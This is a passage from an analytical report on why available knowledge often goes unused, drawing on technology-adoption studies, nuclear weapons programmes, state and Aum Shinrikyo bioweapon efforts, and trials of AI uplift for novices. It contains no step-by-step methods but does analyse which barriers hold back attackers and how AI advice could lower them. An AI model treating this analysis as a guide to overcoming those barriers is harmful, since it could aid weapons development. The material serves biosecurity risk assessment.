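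Ciphers are an unusually good match for AI. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, says a historical problem is suitable if experts have already identified it, the material is available digitally, and, most importantly, an answer can be clearly proved right or wrong. A long cipher meets all three conditions, and its answer can be checked because only the right key produces sensible text.

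In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and said this fitted AI's strength at searching and testing. The cipher was two lines long, and solutions to shorter ciphers are harder to check. One reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation.

### How much difference easier access makes

The three studies found 7 percent more closely related papers, 18 percent more patents and 67 percent more citations. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things, but none is close to a tenfold increase. The studies also measured people who were already inventing or doing research. The extra patents near a new library came to about one a year for every 31,000 residents, so most people who gained access did nothing measurable with it.

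Who benefits depends on which barrier to access is lowered. Cheaper books helped scientists at poorer institutions, who could already understand them but could not easily get copies. Short explanations on Wikipedia seem to have helped most where scientists could also obtain the underlying papers. None of the studies tested translation, because the German reprints stayed in German, but it should similarly add readers who lack only the language.

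For dangerous knowledge, this suggests that reposting a document people can already find easily would change little, just as patent libraries stopped mattering once patents were online. Gathering scattered material or explaining it could change more. Readers can also learn from a collection which possibilities are worth their attention, which is a risk in itself (an attention hazard). Researchers have begun to use AI models to test directly a separate question, whether a clear explanation is enough for a novice in a laboratory.

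The percentages are only a rough guide to harmful use, since none of the studies looked at people who had to hide what they were doing. If ten capable groups would have tried something anyway, an 18 percent increase means about two more attempts, and a 67 percent increase about seven more. But a group in Pfizer's position, missing only one document, might go from certain failure to success within months. We can learn almost nothing from the studies' averages about how many such groups there are.

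## Why people who know of a technique still do not use it

Many people never use a technique they have heard of, even when they have the skill and equipment and would gain from it. Most of the evidence comes from farming and small manufacturing, where researchers can count the users and sometimes change one condition at a time.

### Hybrid corn

Plant breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less the next year, so farmers have to buy new seed each year. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* describes how the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and reached practically every Iowa farm a little over ten years later, but some farmers adopted it ten years or more after others.

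Their survey covered 259 farmers. According to *Agricultural Innovation*, 10 percent had adopted the seed by 1933 and another 30 percent by 1936, and only two had not adopted it at the time of the survey in 1941. The nine-year average gap between hearing of the seed and planting it comes from this survey. Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service's *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955) gives seven years for Iowa. Both figures are rough because the farmers were recalling when they had first heard of the seed, a decade or more earlier.

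Ryan and Gross thought tradition held the late adopters back. The economist Zvi Griliches found that profit explained most of the differences in adoption between regions. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he described each region's S-shaped adoption curve by when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off.

Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies started where they expected to sell the most. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Much of that gap arose because good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s, not because southern farmers hesitated.

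Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid seed, they switched fastest where they stood to gain most. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, which would add 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that normally yielded 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that yielded 20. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of the acreage because they were not profitable on poorer land. Griliches accepted that personality and education might explain which farmers in a district adopted hybrids first.

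Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, argues that even Iowa farmers had good reason to wait before planting hybrid corn. In the state's field trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded only 9.3 percent more than ordinary corn, which for an average farmer was less than four extra bushels an acre. Hybrid seed cost about $2 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so the farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to cover the cost.

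Even at late-1920s corn prices of 80 to 85 cents a bushel, the average gain would have been worth about $3 an acre, while seed cost almost $3.50 an acre at the leading company's 1930 price. Farmers with the best land could have profited at those prices. Sutch's argument is weaker for the mid-1930s, when corn prices had recovered.

The severe drought of 1936 changed farmers' minds about hybrid corn. One seed company's president recalled that hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the next year. Seed companies spent some of the proceeds on research, and the newer hybrids did better in normal years too.

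Farmers also had reason to distrust the people recommending the seed. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the largest hybrid seed company, became US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. His department's 1936 yearbook advertised yield gains of up to 35 percent from hybrids, far above the average gain in the trials. The Iowa extension service found that farmers suspected business interests of biasing what they read, which partly explains why they relied more on neighbours. Almost no farmers planted only hybrid corn the first time they used it.

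So the nine years include time when the seed was not worth buying and time farmers spent finding out whether it was. Griliches himself had doubts about treating adoption as something that simply happens with time. In a later retrospective, he recalled trying a different model in his thesis, in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

### Adoption lags across countries

Whole countries also take decades, on average, to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a later study of 31 technologies in 139 countries, puts the average at 41 years.

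These averages cover very different technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags have clearly become shorter, but the newest figures exaggerate the change. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 could not show a lag of 40 years, and the average excludes countries without it. The 4G figure also counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57 percent of their estimates that were plausible and precise.

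The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Solar power's 56 years run from the first silicon cell, and for much of that time solar electricity was too expensive for ordinary use. A country may also acquire a technology and then hardly use it, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates the date of arrival separately from the intensity of use.

A country's lag in adopting a technology therefore reflects a mix of ignorance, poverty, missing infrastructure and lack of interest, so it doesn't measure how long people who know of the technology hesitate to use it. The lag is even weaker evidence about first use, because somebody elsewhere had already used the technology, often decades before the average country adopted it.

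### Seaweed farmers who overlooked a variable

Experiments can separate these causes. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers tie small cuttings, called pods, to lines in the sea and harvest them about a month later, so they get many chances each year to learn what works. Almost all could say how far apart they placed their lines and pods, but 86 percent did not know their pod size, even though it affected their earnings.

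The researchers randomly chose about half of 232 farmers for trials on their own plots. These farmers helped grow pods of different sizes and saw the results, but when the researchers returned, the farmers had not significantly changed their methods compared with the control group. The researchers then gave each of these farmers a summary showing which pod size had earned the most on that farmer's plot. The farmers changed their methods only after receiving this summary.

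The farmers had the data and a financial reason to use it, but did not look at the variable that mattered. Some may have changed their methods because an outside expert recommended it, and the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the effect of noticing the pattern. Either way, someone had to point out which part of the data was important.

### Football makers whose workers lost pay

In Sialkot, Pakistan, workers cut football panels from sheets of artificial leather. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps that waste material. David Atkin and colleagues designed a cutting tool that fitted more pentagons onto each sheet (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). Mathematicians had published essentially the same arrangement in 1990.

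The researchers gave the tool to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed them how to use it. It lowered the cost of making a ball by about 1 percent, enough for nearly every firm to profit from using it. But after 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it for a substantial amount of production.

Most firms paid their cutters by the piece. The new tool slowed the cutters down at first, so they lost income while the owners kept all the savings. Some cutters told the owners that the tool did not work well, and the owners often believed them.

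To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 31 of the firms. In about half of them, they offered one cutter and one printer roughly a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the tool. Five of these firms then adopted the tool, while no additional firm in the comparison group did. With so few firms, the size of the effect is uncertain. The payment was small relative to most firms' potential savings, so an owner who had understood the problem could have solved it cheaply.

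### Textile firms that doubted standard practices

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, worked with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. The firms had survived for years without many practices that are routine elsewhere, such as recording why cloth was defective or tracking spare yarn. The researchers listed 38 of these practices and hired consultants to introduce them.

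In one experiment, consultants spent a month assessing each of 20 plants and recommending changes. They then spent four more months helping 14 of the plants put the advice into practice. Those 14 adopted many more of the recommended practices than the other six, and their productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year.

Owners had never heard of some of the more advanced practices. They knew about many of the basic ones but did not believe these would be profitable. For instance, an owner whose cloth was no worse than that of local competitors saw no reason to measure defects. Competition did not correct the mistake quickly, because high tariffs kept out foreign cloth and the number of family members available to run a business limited how far it could grow.

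The consultants supplied labour and regular attention as well as information, so the 17 percent doesn't measure the effect of persuasion alone. The control plants also received advice but changed much less. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. One common reason was a change of plant manager, as one would expect from organisational forgetting.

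### Farmers who put off buying fertiliser

Sometimes people believe in a technique and intend to use it, but don't. Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson worked with maize farmers in western Kenya for *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (2011). In their earlier trials on farmers' own land, a modest amount of fertiliser returned about 70 percent a year on the money spent. Of the farmers who took part in those trials, 98 percent said they would use fertiliser the next season, but only 37 percent did.

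The researchers suspected that farmers put off buying fertiliser. Farmers had money just after the harvest but did not need fertiliser until months later, and by then they had often spent the money. The largest experiment randomly varied what more than 900 farmers were offered and when. Some could buy fertiliser at the normal price with free delivery, but only if they paid soon after the harvest. This offer raised use by 47 to 70 percent, at least as much as halving the price later in the season.

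Delivery alone can't explain this, because it had much less effect when the researchers offered it later. The farmers may have lacked both a safe way to save money and the self-control not to spend it, and buying early solves both problems.

Some Kenyan farmers have good reason to avoid a recommended practice. Tavneet Suri's *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011) found that some farmers who did not plant hybrid maize would have gained little from it, while others would have gained a lot but faced high costs in getting the seed and fertiliser. People who do adopt a technique may still not adopt later improvements to it. *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* notes that the country's first hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt. But farmers have been slow to replace old hybrids with new ones, and a variety released in 1986 still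 dominates.

### The 17-year lag in medicine

Health researchers often say that it takes 17 years for research to reach patients. The usual source is *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), in which Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren estimated that 14 percent of original research benefits patients after an average of 17 years. They did not follow a set of discoveries for that long. They added together estimates for separate stages:

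- about 1.4 years for a paper to go through submission and publication and enter databases
- 6.3 years for its findings to reach reviews and textbooks
- 9.3 years for doctors to put them into practice.

Balas and Boren estimated the length of the last and longest stage from nine procedures, including flu vaccination and eye examinations for people with diabetes. They compared each procedure's then-current rate of use with the date of a landmark trial and found that use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would take 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients. Subtracting the 6.3 years for the previous stage leaves 9.3 years for the last one.

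The calculation assumes that use grows at a constant rate, although adoption normally starts slowly and then speeds up. The 50 percent threshold is also arbitrary, and a threshold of 25 percent would give about nine years instead of 17. Nine procedures are too few to represent medicine, and researchers tend to study procedures that doctors have been slow to adopt.

Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays between medical research and its use in practice in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. Several gave averages near 17 years, but the studies used different start and end points, so the agreement means little. Some counted from basic research and others from a clinical trial, and some stopped when a guideline appeared, which may be long before most doctors follow it. Part of the delay is spent checking that a treatment is safe, so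 a shorter lag would not always be better.

Medicine can move much faster. In June 2020, a large British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The UK government approved its use in hospitals the day the researchers announced the result. Hospitals had the drug in stock, and doctors already knew it, trusted the trial and had patients who were dying. Seventeen years is best treated as a rough figure for practices that spread slowly, and is a poor guide to how soon someone can use a finding they urgently want.

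### Which causes would hold back an attacker

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) attributes delays in adoption to people gaining different amounts from an innovation, holding different beliefs about it, hearing of it at different times or being slow to act. The cases above suggest a similar list, but with conflicts inside organisations added and not having heard of the innovation removed.

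| Cause | Example | What changed behaviour | Would it hold back a determined attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | Hybrid corn before 1937 | Drought, then better seed | Often, while easier methods exist |
| Missing attention | Seaweed farmers | A summary of the results | Yes, until someone points out the problem |
| Misaligned incentives | Football makers | A bonus for workers | Only in an organisation |
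| Distrust | Textile firms | Consultants working on site | For a time, especially without outside contacts |
| Delay | Kenyan farmers | An early offer with a deadline | Probably not for long |

Harmful techniques go unused mostly because they offer little benefit to the people who know of them, nearly all of whom have no wish to hurt anybody. This doesn't restrain the few who do, but they still have to choose between methods, and a difficult new weapon offers little to someone who can do what they want with a gun. That could change quickly if the new method became easier or an attack showed that it worked, much as the 1936 drought suddenly made hybrid corn attractive.

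Determination helps less when people don't notice what matters. The seaweed farmers depended on their crop and had grown it many times, yet they had not learned from practice what they were overlooking. An attacker usually has far fewer attempts to learn from. But one sentence from an expert may be enough to remove this barrier. An AI model could also remove it, if its advice is correct and the user can recognise that.

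A person working alone has no employees who lose pay when a method changes, but members of a larger group may hide failures from their leader or prefer the methods they already know. The leader may find this harder to discover than a factory owner would, because secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the work. Firing or threatening people would probably make them hide more. Paying them to report honestly might work, as the bonuses did in Sialkot, but the leader would first have to realise there was a problem.

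Secrecy also makes distrust harder to overcome. Iowa farmers could plant a few acres of hybrid corn and ask a neighbour about it. Someone planning a crime has few people to ask, and even a small trial may injure them or attract the police. The instructions may also be false, and the person offering help may be an informant. A group may overcome this distrust if it is patient and can test its work in private, or if it learns that someone else has succeeded.

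Delay is the weakest protection because it stops only people who keep putting things off, and they are, almost by definition, not determined. The Kenyan evidence suggests that many people who say they intend to carry out an attack never will, even if they mean it at the time. But a deadline or a leader who checks on progress could make them act, and people who don't tend to procrastinate would already have begun.

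The averages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how long an attacker would take. Five firms in Sialkot adopted the new tool without any bonus, and some Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn ten years before their neighbours. When a single user can cause the harm, these early adopters are a better guide, though none of them had to work in secret or teach themselves a dangerous skill.

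## Weapons programmes that worked from public or stolen knowledge

Weapons programmes resemble an attacker more closely than farmers and factory owners do, because they mostly work in secret, on something dangerous, with members who badly want to succeed. Several began with published or stolen knowledge, and historians know roughly how long they took.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and China was about to. President Kennedy had warned the year before that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American analysts called whichever country got the bomb next the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began a secret experiment to test whether such a country could design a bomb from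 public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published much of what the government has released about the experiment.

Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. According to Nautilus's *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory picked them because they knew so little about the subject. They had to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

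The physicists could read only unclassified material, but they still needed security clearances because under American law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as it existed. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and experienced bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. They could also use Livermore's computers.

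Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time, or about three person-years. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and finished their draft report in December 1966. They thought they could have finished much sooner if they had chosen the simpler of the two types of bomb that the United States built in 1945. They preferred the other type partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory said that a real government might care more about quick results.

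Nobody built the weapon, but the physicists held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967 and then briefed government agencies. James Frank, a veteran designer, told Dobson only after the last briefing, at Livermore, that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The government has kept the detailed reasons for this verdict secret, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's judgement.

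A real Nth country would then have had to build the weapon. The physicists assumed it already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. Their report estimated the plants to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The country would also have had to do its own tests, whereas Dobson and his colleagues got reliable answers from experts instead.

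Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was nuclear material, not know-how. That seems right for the design, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could make the parts. Frank also doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a few able people can make substantial progress using public documents, without a teacher, if they know the goal is possible.

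### The bomb programmes that followed the first

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, had a much larger task than its founders expected. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including secretaries. By 1945 it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical problems that the physicists had considered simple turned out to be hard.

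MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that later programmes had to relearn much of what Los Alamos had learned, even when they had its results. The article gives approximate dates for the programmes and is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
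| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen American documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few papers left by Soviet advisers |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

The Soviet Union had the best stolen information. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the American bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, which officials thought was a lot, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that the documents had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations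 and experiments.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a manual from memory. None of them had seen every part of the work, however, and they knew what some components should be like but not how to make them. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British had meant to copy the American bomb but changed the design, partly for safety reasons.

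China got less. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb but never delivered one. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded documents that the Chinese managed to read. The Soviets were more generous with general nuclear training, which they gave to thousands of Chinese engineers.

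Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master it. Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, thinks the design made very little difference to Pakistan's speed. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies and searched the published literature thoroughly, but its programme had run for some fifteen years without producing a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that the country was short of skilled people.

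Even American weapons designers with full access to American documents could fail. When the government opened Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two test devices failed, and one left its tower standing. The new laboratory was deliberately trying something different from Los Alamos, however, so these were not failed attempts to follow instructions.

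These histories are better evidence that plans were insufficient than of how much time the plans saved. Having a design to copy may still have saved Britain time, even though France took as long without one, because all these countries also had to produce nuclear material and the figures don't separate that from the design work. The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating war, and no later programme had the resources of the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record can't establish how many years it takes to design a bomb.

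They also mention evidence against their view. As far as they could tell, every other country's first test worked, which would be surprising if the craft were very hard to reinvent. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also did so faster than it had. Tacit knowledge probably matters most for a programme's first weapon.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

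If making nuclear weapons requires skills that exist only in people, a country could lose the ability to make them even with all its documents intact. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Someone could still make them again, but would have to repeat much of the original process of invention. They suggest that a gap of about two generations might be enough for this to happen.

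They based this partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer programs only approximate what happens in an explosion, so a designer needs judgment, which comes from working with experienced colleagues and seeing tests. Some recalled that confidence in the programs grew during the three-year halt in testing that began in 1958, especially as senior people left. That confidence collapsed when testing resumed and revealed an effect the programs had badly underestimated.

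Designers who wanted testing to continue had an obvious reason to say that judgment was important, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that colleagues who favoured a test ban thought so too. A bigger limitation is that most of the designers had worked on advanced weapons, which have less margin for error than cruder ones.

The claim is qualified for three reasons. People would still know that the weapons are possible, which would encourage them to keep trying. They could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or in other military work. And they might find a simpler route than any government has taken, because governments wanted their first bomb to lead to a modern arsenal. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nothing they found rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They think South Africa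 took some short cuts.

Dennis accepts most of the history but argues that missing tacit knowledge only slows a weapons programme, calling it a "show slower". He reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Yet other countries made weapons without help from any of them. He doubts, however, that Libya could have used the complete weapons factory that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently offered it, because it is unclear who in Libya could have run it.

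Programmes can also acquire tacit knowledge legally. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often for civilian work. South Africa sent five of its laboratory heads to train at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After the Cold War, Western governments worried that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for hostile states. Carrigan says the feared exodus never happened, though Dennis cites a 2011 report suggesting that Iran hired one such scientist.

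Carrigan also gives a rare estimate of the losses caused by one piece of missing know-how. Iran had all the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges to enrich uranium, but many of the centrifuges destroyed themselves when they ran. The engineers eventually traced the problem to a small habit of the technicians who assembled them. She thinks Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work. A programme might meet dozens of such problems, and some would take much longer to solve, but a funded team could easily recover from this one.

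In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) broadens the idea of uninvention to mean dismantling the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. He concedes that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. The recovery of Fogbank supports this. Uninvention is therefore best understood as lengthening the time a country would need to rearm, which helps anyone trying to stop it.

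### State biological weapons programmes

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that biological weapons are not easy to make, though people often assume they are because they need much smaller factories than nuclear weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She spent two years in Kazakhstan studying what remained of the Soviet programme, and interviewed people who had worked on it and on the American one.

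Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, review the book, which argues that nuclear materials behave predictably, but living organisms change and are sensitive to handling. Laboratory workers constantly adjust their methods and seldom write the changes down. A programme therefore depends on whether its members stay together, trust one another and share what they have learned. It also depends on outside conditions such as money, foreign help and political leaders' interest.

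Both superpowers did badly by this standard. The Soviet programme suffered from rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy, and some of its staff faked results to satisfy their superiors. The American programme had no unified management, went through repeated reorganisations and was seldom a priority. Both programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another.

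The Soviet Union produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons, according to a defector whom Eden cites. Poor organisation made the programme wasteful but did not stop it. A state that can afford such waste may eventually succeed, while a small group with the same faults would run out of money or get caught.

The reviewer Philip Egert gives another example from the book, a much-debated influenza study that filled eight journal pages. The scientists had spent ten years preparing for the experiment and four years doing it. A short article can rest on years of experience, but the time a discovery took is a poor estimate of how long copying it would take, because the copier knows what worked and can skip the dead ends. As with the sapphire measurements, only an attempt to copy the work would show how much of those fourteen years someone else would need.

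Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hidden weapons programmes struggle more than open ones because their members can share less of what they know. Dividing the work so that no member can betray the rest also stops members from correcting each other's mistakes.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. Asahara predicted the end of the world and later decided to help bring it about. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reports a multi-year study of the group's weapons work, which included interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises its findings.

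The cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then begun a doctorate on viruses, but he had little practical experience with bacteria, which he needed to grow.

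His first project was botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Aum began work on it in earnest in 1990, after a humiliating defeat in parliamentary elections. Mice given the group's product stayed healthy, as did a member who fell into a production tank. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks near targets that included the parliament and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed. It shut its facilities that autumn because it feared a police raid.

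Aum started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993 it sprayed a liquid from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The bacteria turned out to be a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease in people. A second attempt with botulinum toxin also failed. In more than three years, the biological programme apparently did not make anyone ill.

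The chemical programme got further. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) lists three attacks with the nerve agent sarin. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but its equipment broke down and contaminated the attackers. That June it killed seven people in Matsumoto. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500. The cult had hoped to kill far more.

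Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill each needed. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that people with suitable training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

Bleek thinks the biological programme failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task. For example, the cult sprayed a product that had just proved harmless to mice. But the chemical programme had the same leader, money and secrecy, and it killed people, so bad leadership can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because different specialists worked on each programme. A better biologist might have avoided the first mistake, but Bleek expects the cult would then have met several more obstacles.

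### What warnings taught the attackers

Asahara had heard American officials say that biological weapons were easy to make. Bleek reports that, after repeated failures, Asahara decided the warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the US government intended this.

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001 and published extracts in 2004. This is the clearest known example of an attention hazard, because the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to a possibility that had been public for decades.

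The same memo recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start, so Zawahiri evidently did not expect reading to be enough. Al-Qaeda is not known to have ever carried out a biological attack, so the warnings seem to have given it a motive but not the skill. They could have done far more harm if they had reached a group that already had a competent microbiologist.

### Few cases, bad management and newer tools

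Bleek counts only two known cases in which a non-state actor tried to make and spread a biological weapon through the air, or to use anthrax at all. One is Aum, and the other is the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. If so, he already had the training, equipment and bacteria, and needed no instructions from the public literature.

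Two attempts, one of them successful, are too few to estimate the odds of success with any precision. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The difference between the two cases is more informative than the success rate. The cult had far more money and people, but an experienced insider would have had far more of the relevant skill.

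Secrecy hides both failures and successes. Hardly anyone would know about Aum's biological attacks if the cult had disbanded in 1994, so other groups may have failed without leaving a trace, which would make success even rarer than it looks. But governments also hide programmes that work, as the Soviet Union did when it kept making biological weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. Historians are therefore likely to miss both small failures and competent state programmes, and they can't tell from the known cases which they miss more often.

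It is also hard to separate missing skill from bad management. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats management as one factor in whether skill spreads within a programme, so for her the two are parts of one explanation. The difference matters for predicting the next case, because a group can replace a poor leader or learn from Aum's published mistakes much faster than it can train a microbiologist. Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept. They would still have to work in secret, though, and secrecy causes some of the bad management.

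Technology has changed since most of these programmes ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in the 1990s that a bomb programme could already buy computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with machines for work that earlier programmes had done by hand. They treated Iraq as a test of whether such purchases remove the need for skill. Iraq's slow progress suggests that skill was still needed, at least until 1991, although air raids and export controls also slowed the programme.

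Biology has changed more. Eden points out that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book does not discuss CRISPR, a gene-editing method introduced in 2012 that is much easier to use than earlier ones. She asks which skills the new tools still require and which they make unnecessary. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since argued that new tools and AI do not remove the tacit knowledge barrier, because each brings problems that take new expertise to solve. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is among those who think people overrate this barrier.

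Her argument fits the early years of a tool better than the later ones, as the history of PCR shows. A group today can also buy services that the Soviet programme had to provide for itself. AI models have improved greatly since she gave that interview in January 2024, so we can't tell from older programmes how much today's models help someone who has the documents but not the skill.

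## Trials of whether AI supplies the skill that text leaves out

In 2023 Sandbrink predicted that AI assistants would lower the barriers posed by weak and communal tacit knowledge but leave the barrier of bodily skill largely in place. He thought that tailored instructions and troubleshooting might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, who failed at an important step even though he had the relevant protocols. He acknowledged that most of this was speculation and called for trials comparing AI with ordinary internet searches.

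Researchers have since run such trials, mostly with models released in 2025. By then AI was beating experts in written tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

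### Biology tasks on a computer

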